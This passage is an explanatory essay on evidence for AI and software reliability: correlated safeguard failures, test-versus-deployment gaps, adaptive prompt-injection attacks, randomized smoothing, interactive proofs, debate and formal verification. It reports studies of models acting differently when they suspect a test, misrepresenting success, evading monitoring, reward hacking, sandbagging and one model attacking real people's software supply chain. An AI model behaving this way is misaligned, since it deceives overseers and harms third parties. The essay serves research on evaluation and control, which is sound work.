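Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students criticized the experiment for years. They argued that it was a casual classroom exercise on a small problem, and that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment with six programs, only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults does not show how often programs fail on the same input, and that the UCLA group had not reported this. They also pointed to a NASA-led study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which used 20 programs from four universities and a development method close to the one the critics recommended.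 One of the critics, John Kelly, took part in that study, which also found that the programs did not fail independently.

The critics were right that several versions can be better than one. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, a single program failed on an average of 7 inputs in 10,000, while three programs voting failed on about 4 in 100,000, or about 17 times less often. If the programs had failed independently, the voting rate would have been about one in a million. A safety case could reasonably claim the measured improvement, but multiplying the failure rates would have overstated it by a factor of about 40.

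For systems that must almost never fail, nobody can measure the improvement either. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for such systems, and that the informal arguments for it are too weak to make it an axiom.

### Two safeguards that share a tenth of their failures

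An AI company might train a model to refuse harmful requests and add a separate filter that checks its answers. Suppose each safeguard misses one harmful request in 1,000. If they fail independently, both miss one request in a million. If a tenth of the requests that get past one safeguard also get past the other, both miss one in 10,000. Adding the filter then reduces failures by a factor of 10 instead of 1,000.

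This much overlap can arise without any common fault. Suppose 1 percent of harmful requests are hard to recognize, and each safeguard misses a tenth of the hard ones and catches all the others. Each then misses one request in 1,000. Even if the two fail independently on any given hard request, a hundredth of the hard ones will get past both, or one request in 10,000. David Eckhardt, who led the NASA study, had worked out the general theory with Larry Lee in 1985.

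About 3,000 clean tests of each safeguard would support the figure of one in 1,000. Without evidence of independence, those tests show only that the two fail together at most once in 1,000 requests. Showing directly that they fail together less than once in a million would take about 3 million clean tests of the pair. Multiplying the probabilities of different branches of a safety argument also requires evidence that the branches are independent.

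Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have cut the cost of writing a program so much that people are experimenting with many versions of the same program. Companies also use one model to check another's work. Both practices depend on different models making different mistakes.

In 2025 Elliot Kim, Avi Garg, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg compared the errors of more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models picking at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies. The same year, Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that models acting as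 judges favor models similar to themselves.

These results come from tests of knowledge and reasoning, and the 60 percent covers only questions that both models got wrong. The figure does not show how often a particular model and its monitor would miss the same harmful action. A company that relies on the pair has to measure that rate.

### Changes in users, tasks and wording

Independent tests still give the wrong failure rate if they come from the wrong population. For example, a model might fail on one coding request in 10,000 and one medical request in 100. If 1 percent of the test requests are medical and the rest are coding, it fails about 1 test in 5,000. If medical questions grow to 20 percent of requests after release, the rate rises to about 1 in 500, although the model hasn't changed and the tester made no mistake.

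In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) measured how much such changes matter for ChatGPT. They took conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, had a new model write the next reply, and counted 20 kinds of misbehavior in the replies. To isolate the effect of changing conversations, they ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own period of use and on those from GPT-5.2's. The change in conversations alone would have put their forecasts off by a factor of at most about 2.5. Even public conversations from 2023 and 2024 were informative. Forecasts based on them were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent ones.

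That is fairly reassuring for a chatbot whose users change gradually. Williams and colleagues warn that it gives little evidence about what happens when a new model can do things its predecessor could not, because people will then give it tasks that do not appear in the old conversations.

Levy and Perl cite research in which, after minor changes in syntax, leading models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5 to 20 percent. A tester who uses one wording of each request may therefore learn little about the others. She can sample several wordings, but these form a cluster, like prompts from one template, so she still needs many different requests.

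### Models that recognize tests

Some models can tell that they are in a test, and may behave differently because of it. According to the UK AI Security Institute's report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

The worst case for a safety argument would be a model that behaves well whenever it considers that it might be in a test. Only about 40 of 1,000 clean tests would then provide evidence about ordinary use. Even if those 40 were otherwise typical, they would show only that the failure rate is probably below 7 percent.

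But the 96 percent figure measures how often the model considered that it might be in a test, not how often it believed this or acted on it. A model that suspected a test just as often in ordinary use might behave the same way in both settings. To judge whether it would, a developer needs to know how often the suspicion arises in ordinary use and how it affects the model's behavior.

Williams and colleagues compared tests with ordinary use for an older model, GPT-5.2. When shown complete conversations and asked whether each was a test, it classified at least 98.9 percent of every group of standard tests as tests, along with 5.4 percent of real conversations. Without being asked, it mentioned an evaluation in its written reasoning in 27 percent of a set of tests for scheming and 0.018 percent of real conversations. So GPT-5.2 could tell most tests from ordinary use, but usually didn't mention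 this in its reasoning. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports an even larger gap for Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified 80 percent of evaluations but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3 percent of interactions.

Experiments that change what a model believes give better evidence about how those beliefs affect its behavior. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2, the generally available version of Mythos 5.2, on a task with a tempting shortcut. The model cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in 7 percent when the prompt began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same sentence made little difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it. The experiment was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

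Researchers can also alter a model's internal signals. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behavior, and that adding it reduced such behavior. An Anthropic system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* describes moderate increases in misaligned behavior after researchers suppressed one such signal. In both cases, the ordinary test results made the models look safer than they were.

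Tests can also make a model look less safe than it is in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed its results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct. Some of the bad results may therefore have come from models misunderstanding the test's purpose.

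It is still unclear how awareness of being tested affects Mythos 5.2's behavior. In Anthropic's audits, reviewers with access to the model's internal signals judged that this awareness had shaped a concrete choice in 43 percent of transcripts, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, good behavior in the tests is weak evidence of good behavior in use, but it is not evidence of bad behavior.

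Bad behavior in what a model suspects is a test is harder to dismiss, because the suspicion may be wrong. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at the AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software supply chain of real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat such behavior as important evidence of misalignment, even when the model reasons that the situation is a simulation.

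### Making tests more like use

Replaying real conversations can make test prompts more representative and make it harder for a model to tell that it is being tested. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 percent of Williams and colleagues' replayed conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones. The team's forecasts of how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. The least accurate forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual figure was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real system, which engineers may be able to fix.

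Williams and colleagues' forecasts were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, according to the scoring rule they had chosen in advance. But the forecasts came closer than that assumption in 8 of the 11 cases where a behavior's rate changed by at least half. A million replayed conversations, like any other sample of that size, will probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million.

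Coding agents are harder to replay because they edit files and call other programs, and letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues used another model to simulate the results of those actions. A judge model then tried to pick the real run from pairs of one real and one simulated run. When the simulator had the original code, records of past tool use and read-only access to network services, the judge chose the simulated run 49.5 percent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. When the simulator lacked these aids, the judge chose the simulated run 11.6 percent of the time.

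Even if a judge cannot tell simulated runs from real ones, the tested model may still be able to. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for AI companies, argues that outside testers need access to a model's internals to detect any awareness of being tested that its written reasoning doesn't mention, and to adjust that awareness during a test.

Developers can also measure behavior in use. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of misrepresenting success in around 2 percent and severe cases of evading monitoring in about as many. Such data avoids the gap between test and use, but developers can collect it only after people have been exposed to the risk. A company can limit exposure by releasing a model to a small group first, but it then has to argue that later users will resemble the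 early ones.

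## Adversarial inputs and randomized checks that withstand them

A failure rate measured on ordinary prompts predicts how often users will run into a model's faults by accident, but it is much less informative about people who look for the faults on purpose. If a model fails on one prompt in a million, finding a failure with random prompts will take about a million attempts, which a program sending a hundred prompts a second will make in about three hours. A search that learns from the model's answers may need far fewer. The failure rate therefore puts only an upper limit on the effort needed to find a failure, while a safety case that has to consider attackers needs a lower limit.

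### Random noise and deliberate search

An image classifier can withstand heavy random noise and still give the wrong answer after a deliberate change that nobody can see. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, so a small change to the image is a step in a space with that many dimensions. If the boundary between "cat" and "dog" is flat, a step in a random direction typically covers only about 1/388 of its length toward the boundary, because 388 is the square root of 150,528. An attacker who steps straight at the boundary can therefore reach it with a change hundreds of times smaller. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) noted in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that most early defenses against such changes later failed against stronger attacks.

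Defenses for language models have a similar record. Much of the recent work concerns prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file that an AI agent will read. Researchers can test a defense with a fixed set of attacks or with adaptive attacks, which they revise in response to that defense. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports the success rate of the most effective attack of each kind against several defenses on one small model. The average was 21.7 percent for fixed attacks and 41.8 percent for adaptive ones. Some of the defenses that had done best against fixed attacks let through up to half of the adaptive ones. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites two larger surveys with worse results. In one, adaptive attacks beat each of eight published defenses more than half the time, and the other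 reported success rates above 90 percent against twelve defenses.

An adaptive attack that fails is weak evidence of safety, because the attacker may have searched badly. *RAISED* (2026), which presents another defense against prompt injection, reports an automated adaptive search against its own system that never received a signal it could use to improve its attempts. The paper does not count the failed attack as a success for the defense, and claims robustness only against attacks chosen in advance. A better search may not be enough either, because Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can plant a fault that no feasible amount of black-box testing will find.

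Only a worst-case guarantee would give the missing lower limit. The Miller–Rabin primality test has such a guarantee even for numbers chosen by an adversary, because its randomness comes from the bases that the tester draws. A few methods for checking AI systems and their outputs also rely on the tester's own random choices.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns any image classifier into a slower one that provably gives the same answer for every image within a certain distance of the original. The new classifier's answer is whichever one the old classifier gives most often when somebody adds random noise to the image. Cohen and colleagues certify an answer as follows:

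1. Choose a noise level σ.
2. Make 100 copies of the image and add fresh noise to every number in each copy, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Run the old classifier on the copies and note its most common answer.
3. Repeat this with 100,000 new copies and count how many get that answer.
4. Use the count to calculate a lower bound, p, on the probability that a noisy copy gets that answer. This bound is too high in at most one run in a thousand.
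5. If p is more than one half, certify the answer within a distance of R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, give no certificate.

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is how many standard deviations above the average a value must be to exceed a share p of a normal distribution. It is 0 for 50 percent, about 1 for 84 percent and about 2 for 97.7 percent. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in brightness, which is measured from 0 to 1.

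Suppose σ is 0.5 and 97,900 of the 100,000 copies are classified as "dog". The lower bound p is then about 97.7 percent, and R is 0.5 × 2, or 1. Within this limit, an attacker could turn one pixel from black to white, or change a thousand pixels by 8 brightness levels out of 255, but no such change can alter the new classifier's answer.

The proof uses the classifier most favorable to the attacker. Changing the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies. Among all classifiers that answer "dog" for 97.7 percent of the original cloud, the one whose share of "dog" answers falls most after the shift has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, two standard deviations from the original center. A shift of two standard deviations brings the center of the cloud to that boundary, so the classifier answers "dog" for exactly half the copies. Any smaller shift leaves "dog" in the majority. Since the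 proof covers the worst possible classifier, it needs no assumption about how the real one works. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger distance from the original percentage alone.

The attacker may know the classifier, the noise level and the method, but must not be able to predict the noise. Otherwise, an attacker could search for an image whose 100,000 noisy copies happened to be misleading, much as Albrecht and colleagues constructed composites for libraries with predictable bases. An attacker who submits thousands of images will also get a few false certificates by luck, at a rate of up to one in a thousand. The user can reduce that rate by demanding more confidence, which hardly changes the certified distances.

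Certifying larger distances is expensive. Even if every copy gets the same answer, n copies can only show that the probability of a different answer is probably below about 7/n, which is the rule from statistical testing with 99.9 instead of 95 percent confidence. This limits the distance:

| Noisy copies, all with the same answer | Largest distance certified | With σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5σ | 0.75 |
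| 1,000 | 2.5σ | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.2σ | 1.6 |
| 100,000 | 3.8σ | 1.9 |
| 1 million | 4.3σ | 2.2 |

Doubling the distance that can be certified with 100,000 copies would take hundreds of trillions of copies. The user can choose a larger σ instead, but heavier noise hides the content of the image. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand categories, Cohen and colleagues' classifiers gave correct and certified answers for 49 percent of images at a distance of 0.5, 37 percent at 1 and 12 percent at 3. The classifier certified at a distance of 3 was right on only 44 percent of unaltered images.

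Certification also took 110 seconds per image. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time needed to certify 50,000 ImageNet images at more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. It trains a second network to predict the results of the sampling, then calibrates those predictions on a set of examples. This kind of calibration normally assumes that later images come from the same source as the examples, but an attacker can violate that assumption.

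The highest recent figures also come from methods that sample less. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 81 percent certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, at a distance where the best earlier method in its comparison reached 29 percent. Distance here is the sum of the sizes of the changes to an image. The method calculates the effect of the noise from a linear approximation of the network, so an error in the approximation could make a certified distance too large. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends the analysis of sample sizes to models that take both images and text.

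A certificate covers only changes within the stated distance. Rotating a photograph of a dog moves it much farther than that, although people still see the same dog. Text is even harder because two requests can mean the same thing and share hardly any words, and nobody has a measure of distance that covers all the ways of rewording a request. So for a chatbot, smoothing proves robustness against only a small part of what an attacker might try.

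### Checking a result from an untrusted computer

Sometimes whoever supplies the result may be the adversary. A hospital that rents a large AI model from a cloud company might want to know whether the company ran that model or a cheaper one. Lecture notes from MIT trace the general method to the mid-1980s, when Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs, in which a powerful prover makes a claim and a weaker verifier asks questions about it before accepting or rejecting it. Thaler's *A Crash Course on Fast Interactive Proofs* gives the two requirements. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim. Soundness means that the verifier will very probably reject a false claim, even if a cheating prover has unlimited computing power.

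Rūsiņš Freivalds published one of the simplest such checks in 1977. Suppose a prover claims that the product of two matrices, A and B, is C. The verifier could multiply them herself, but for matrices with 10,000 rows and columns this takes about a trillion multiplications by the standard method. Instead, she picks a random column r of 0s and 1s, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and checks whether the final column equals C times r. This takes about 300 million multiplications.

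For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the prover's C has 51 in place of 50. If r is (1, 1), then B times r is (11, 15), and A times that is (41, 93). C times r is (41, 94), so the verifier rejects C. If r is (1, 0), both sides give (19, 43) and the verifier misses the error.

A wrong C passes at most half the time in any one round, whatever the matrices are. If an entry of C is wrong, switching the number in r that multiplies it between 0 and 1 changes the difference between the two sides, so the sides cannot agree for both settings. With twenty independent rounds, a wrong matrix passes less than once in a million attempts. *Maverick* (2026) explains that the verifier can also do the arithmetic modulo a large prime and draw each number in r from the whole range below it. The chance of error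 in one round is then at most one divided by that prime.

The algebra makes a single wrong number among a hundred million as easy to catch as a matrix full of errors. If the verifier instead recalculated 300 randomly chosen entries, she would almost certainly miss a single wrong one. The check works only if the prover commits to C before learning r. A prover who knew that r would be (1, 0) could put anything in the second column.

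Running a language model is largely matrix multiplication, so *Maverick* uses Freivalds' check to verify it. The check saves no time when applied directly to a matrix and a single column, because it takes as long as the multiplication itself. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) adds that an auditor needs some further proof to run the check on a model whose weights are secret. Even if the check shows that the arithmetic is correct, the model's answer can still be harmful.

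The sum-check protocol extends the same idea to longer calculations. Suppose a prover claims to know the sum of a polynomial over every combination of 60 variables that can each be 0 or 1, which is about a billion billion terms. Katz, in *ZK Proofs*, sets out the rounds:

1. The prover sends a polynomial in the first variable alone, which should be the total over all the other variables.
2. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed sum.
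3. She picks a random number, puts it in place of the first variable, and sends it to the prover. The polynomial's value at that number becomes the new claim.
4. They repeat this for each variable. At the end, the verifier calculates the original polynomial at a single random point and compares it with the last claim.

If the claimed sum is false, the prover has to send a false polynomial in the first round to pass the check in step 2. Two different polynomials of degree 3 agree at most at three points, so the false one will almost certainly have the wrong value at the verifier's random number. The prover must then defend another false claim, and this continues until the last step, where the verifier can see the error for herself. With arithmetic modulo a prime near 2⁶¹, a false sum passes all 60 rounds less than once in 10¹⁶ attempts.

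### Models trained to prove their answers

Interactive proofs can also check a model's individual answers. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and to prove each answer to a simple program. For 84 and 30, for example, the model should answer 6 and also give the numbers −1 and 3. The program checks that 6 divides both 84 and 30 and that −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 is 6. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide this sum, so no common divisor can be larger than 6.

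The program's guarantee is worst-case, because it rejects every wrong answer from any model, but the model's ability to produce proofs is only average-case. On 1,000 pairs of numbers not seen in training, the best version gave the right answer 98.6 percent of the time and proved it 96 percent of the time. For the remaining 4 percent, the user gets no verified answer but is not misled. A version trained without the intermediate steps of the calculation proved only 60.3 percent of its answers. Amit and colleagues suggest that models could also learn to produce certified primes.

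The method needs an exact definition of a correct answer and a verifier proven sound for it. In these experiments, each new task would also need its own model. Nobody can write such a verifier for a question like whether a research report is honest, so a person has to judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that classical theory assumes the verifier carries out every check exactly, whereas people make mistakes.

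Human judgment is also hard to fit into sum-check, because the verifier has to evaluate a polynomial at a random point and a person's opinion isn't defined there. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) cites a proof that no efficient protocol with one prover can handle every computation that relies on a source like human judgment. If the result depends on every one of the person's answers, the verifier has to check them all.

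### Debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, which adds a second prover. Suppose one AI model says that all 500 clauses of a contract are acceptable, but clause 212 is not. A person who reads ten clauses at random will probably miss it. A second model rewarded for finding the bad clause can point to it, and the person then has to read only that clause. Debate depends on the second model to expose a single error, which the algebra does in Freivalds' check.

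The judge therefore depends on the opponent. Chen and colleagues list the conditions: the models must have the same abilities, they must have the right incentives to debate, and one of them must be truthful. Doubly-efficient debate, which Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras introduced in 2023, requires less computing power. As *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarizes it, the honest debater needs only a feasible amount of computation, and the dishonest one gains nothing from exponentially more.

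A dishonest debater may still have an argument whose flaw nobody can find. Primality supplies an example of such an "obfuscated argument". Suppose a debater falsely says that a large number n is prime because nothing between 2 and its square root divides it, and splits this range into two halves, then into quarters, and so on. The opponent may know that n is composite, and so that some part of the range contains a divisor, but cannot say which part without factoring n. If the opponent challenges the wrong half, the debate moves on to a true statement and the liar wins. (Here the opponent could show the judge a witness instead, but most questions have no such shortcut.)

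In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), one model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones, and its opponent, the estimator, gives each a probability instead of having to find the false one. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), this avoids obfuscated arguments for problems that divide into sufficiently stable parts. Stability means that slightly different probabilities for the parts would not change the final answer. A claim that depends on a thousand parts all being true is poorly suited to this method, because an error of a tenth of a percentage point in each estimate could change the conclusion.

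Chen and colleagues instead keep a single prover and limit the calculations to those whose result would stay the same even if a small fraction ε of the human answers were wrong. In the most efficient version, the verifier has to check only about 1/ε answers. They think many tasks could meet this condition with some redundancy, for example by asking several people each question. The contract would be a difficult case because one bad clause makes it unacceptable. Even with several readers for each clause, a few wrong answers about the same clause could change the result.

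### A safety case based on debate

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worked out how a developer might use debate in a safety case. All four of them were at the UK AI Security Institute. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The developer would train the agent through debates and argue that:

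- training has brought both debaters close to their best possible play;
- when both play that well, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases;
- further training during use keeps the fraction small;
- the agent cannot cause unacceptable harm with that many errors.

This argument limits how often the agent is wrong. Buhl and colleagues cannot tell where the remaining errors will occur, so they assume that each one is as harmful as the situation allows. They say that the argument fails where even a few errors could cause great harm.

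It also depends on assumptions. The model must not deliberately avoid successful strategies during training to keep them from being reinforced. Buhl and colleagues say no method can yet guarantee this, which they call a major gap. The debate protocol has to prevent obfuscated arguments. Human judges can make random mistakes, which tend to cancel out in training, but they must make few systematic ones. The questions also have to be stable, and Buhl and colleagues leave the space for evidence of this blank in their diagram. If a question is unstable, prover–estimator debate gives no answer, which is safe but useless. They conclude that nobody can yet make a strong safety argument this way, though they are hopeful that better techniques will help.

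Experiments since then have mostly tested whether debate helps judges, and the results are mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about unfamiliar technologies, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. About half of the participants started with a mistaken belief about the topic. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, which still left them wrong more than two times in five. Questioning a single AI advocate did not help. AI judges did not benefit consistently from debate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, although that drop could be due to chance.

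*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own* (2025), an earlier study of subjective questions, found that whichever model spoke second had a significant advantage. Debaters can learn to exploit such a bias, as attackers exploited the fixed bases in primality tests. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that this happened during training at Google DeepMind. The researchers trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticize the solutions, with a weaker model as the judge. At first the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate, because the judge favored length. The researchers then limited criticisms to 150 words.

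With the limit, debate worked better than training without a critic. A model trained without a critic learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its scores rose as its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7 percent with a critic, 72.6 percent without one, and 77.3 percent when the developers rewarded the model using the correct answers. This is encouraging evidence for the training method, but the experiment did not test the safety case's assumptions about systematic human error or deliberate underperformance.

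### Outside evaluators who draw their own tests

A developer that reports its own test results can choose easy tests, train the model on them, or leave out failures. An outside evaluator prevents the first two by drawing new tests in secret after the developer has finished training. She can prevent the third by running all the tests herself, but that is expensive if experts have to grade every answer.

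In *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026) show how an evaluator can leave most of the work to the developer without having to trust it. In the simplest version, the evaluator draws 10,000 prompts, enough to estimate a failure rate to within about one percentage point. The developer runs the model on all of them and reports a pass or fail for each. The evaluator then secretly picks 300 of the prompts at random and checks those results herself. If the developer has misreported at least 1 percent of the results, she will find a false one about 95 percent of the time. To estimate the failure rate to within g, she has to draw about 1/g² prompts but check only about 1/g results herself, and Couteau and colleagues prove that neither number can be much smaller in general.

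The saving disappears when failures are rare. Suppose the model fails on one prompt in a thousand, and the developer conceals all ten failures among the 10,000 results. The evaluator's 300 checks have only about a 26 percent chance of including any of them. To show that the rate is below one in a thousand, she needs about 3,000 clean tests of her own, with or without the developer's help.

The evaluator and the developer also have to grade answers in nearly the same way. Couteau and colleagues' protocols allow for honest disagreement only if the error the evaluator will tolerate is more than twice the average disagreement. If two teams of graders disagree about 2 percent of answers, she cannot confirm a failure rate with a margin of error below four percentage points.

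Private tests remove the need to trust the developer's figures, but the evaluator still has to trust that she tested the right model. Couteau and colleagues assume that the developer doesn't change the model during the process. *Seal, Then Sample* describes a way to check part of this assumption on models of up to 70 billion parameters. The developer publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the model and later proves that randomly chosen parts of a calculation match it. Regulators would still need to confirm that users get the same model and that it behaves the same way whether or not it detects a test.

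The evaluator's prompts must also resemble real use. She and the developer could generate artificial prompts from a shared random seed that neither controls, such as a lottery result. She would then have to draw fewer prompts, but as Couteau and colleagues acknowledge, people rarely care about a model's performance on artificial prompts for its own sake.

Repeated attempts also weaken a randomized check. If each unacceptable model has a 5 percent chance of passing, a developer that submits 20 has a 64 percent chance that at least one will pass. The evaluator should therefore report every attempt and use new prompts each time, since the developer has seen the old ones.

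Readers of an evaluator's report have to trust that she drew the tests at random. Easwaran raises the same objection to probabilistic proofs. Jackson answers that doubters can run the test again with their own random choices, but this works only if the developer gives them access to the model. If several independent evaluators had access, it would be much harder for any one of them to mislead the public.

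Secret random tests protect against a dishonest developer, whatever it reports, but they measure only how the model behaves on prompts like those the evaluator drew. To learn what an attacker could make the model do, she has to search for failures as an attacker would. If she finds none after a month, she has learned that her own methods take longer than a month, but someone with a better method may find one much sooner.

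## Formal verification and the assumptions behind it

Formal verification can prove a property for every possible input at once by reasoning about what a program's instructions do. A program that reads eight bytes has 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and testing them all at a million a second would take more than half a million years. But the proof still relies on an accurate model of the machine and a suitable specification.

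### The parts of a verified claim

An operating system's kernel controls what every other program on the computer may do, so a fault in it can undo all other protections. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Sydney finished proving that the code of seL4, a small kernel, meets its specification.

| Part | In the 2009 proof of seL4 |
|---|---|
| System model | 8,700 lines of C, with a formal account of what each C statement does |
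| Specification | A description of the effect of every request that a program can make to the kernel |
| Proof | 200,000 lines, showing that the C code does only what the specification allows |
| Proof checker | Isabelle, a program that checks each step |
| Assumed without proof | The compiler, some 600 lines of assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware |

Verifying the kernel took 20 person-years and, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), required 23 lines of proof for every line of C. Klein and colleagues had already found 16 defects through testing, and the verification uncovered another 144.

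The seL4 team later extended its proof to compiled code for some processors, so the proof no longer relies on the compiler there, but it still relies on the processor. In 2018 researchers announced Meltdown and Spectre, two kinds of attack that read other programs' secrets by measuring how long a processor takes to fetch data. The seL4 proofs were correct at every step but did not model such timing, so they could not rule these attacks out.

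A specification can be too weak without containing anything false. Suppose a programmer specifies that a sorting program must return its output in order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this. The programmer should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input, but a proof checker cannot detect that this requirement is missing.

### What testing found in verified software

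A compiler translates source code into machine instructions and can introduce faults into a correct program. CompCert, a C compiler begun by Xavier Leroy, comes with a proof that the translated program behaves like the original. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts it among the first major successes of large-scale software verification. CompCert's proofs are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

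In 2011 Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr of the University of Utah published a comparison of CompCert with ordinary compilers. They used their program Csmith to generate random C programs, compiled each one with several compilers, and ran the results. If two outputs differed, at least one compiler had to be wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every ordinary compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for some valid programs.

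CompCert had bugs too, but the wrong code came from parts that Leroy's team had not verified, such as the stage that first reads the program. Once the developers had fixed these, about six years of processor time turned up no wrong code at all. The other compilers all had bugs in their middle stages, which rearrange a program to make it faster, and CompCert's verified middle stages had none that Csmith could find. This is good evidence that the proof made a difference, because all the compilers faced the same kind of test. (It is also statistical evidence, and covers only the sort of programs that Csmith writes.)

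One of CompCert's bugs was in its model of the processor. An instruction for the PowerPC chip has room for a 16-bit number, but the model set no limit on the number's size, so CompCert sometimes produced instructions that don't exist. The next tool in the chain rejected them, so the programmer got an error message instead of a faulty program.

Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington looked for bugs in three verified distributed systems in 2017. These are programs that run on several computers and have to keep shared data consistent even when some of the machines fail. Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs:

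- Eleven were in unverified code that connected the verified part to the network, the disk or the operating system. In one system, a large enough message would crash a server.
- Three were in specifications. One did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once.
- Two were in the verification tools. If the program that searched for a proof crashed, the tool could report that the proof had succeeded.

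The study found no bugs in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers reach agreement, which are hard to get right. So the proofs had worked, but a fault outside the verified part can still crash a user's server. Testing for a safety case should therefore concentrate on the code and assumptions next to the verified part.

The checker can also be wrong. Proof assistants usually confine the checking to a small core program, called the kernel, so that experts can examine it closely. Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues wrote in 2020 that developers had still found about one critical bug a year in the kernel of Coq (now called Rocq), one of the oldest proof assistants. Such a bug could let someone prove a false statement. People rarely trigger one by accident, but a system that searches millions of proof attempts for anything the checker will accept might find one.

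A verified program also needs other software to run. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes random tests of a Lean-verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library. The tests found a buffer overflow, a fault that lets a program write outside its own memory. The overflow was in the Lean runtime, the unverified code that manages memory for every program written in Lean.

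### Proofs for 123 libraries

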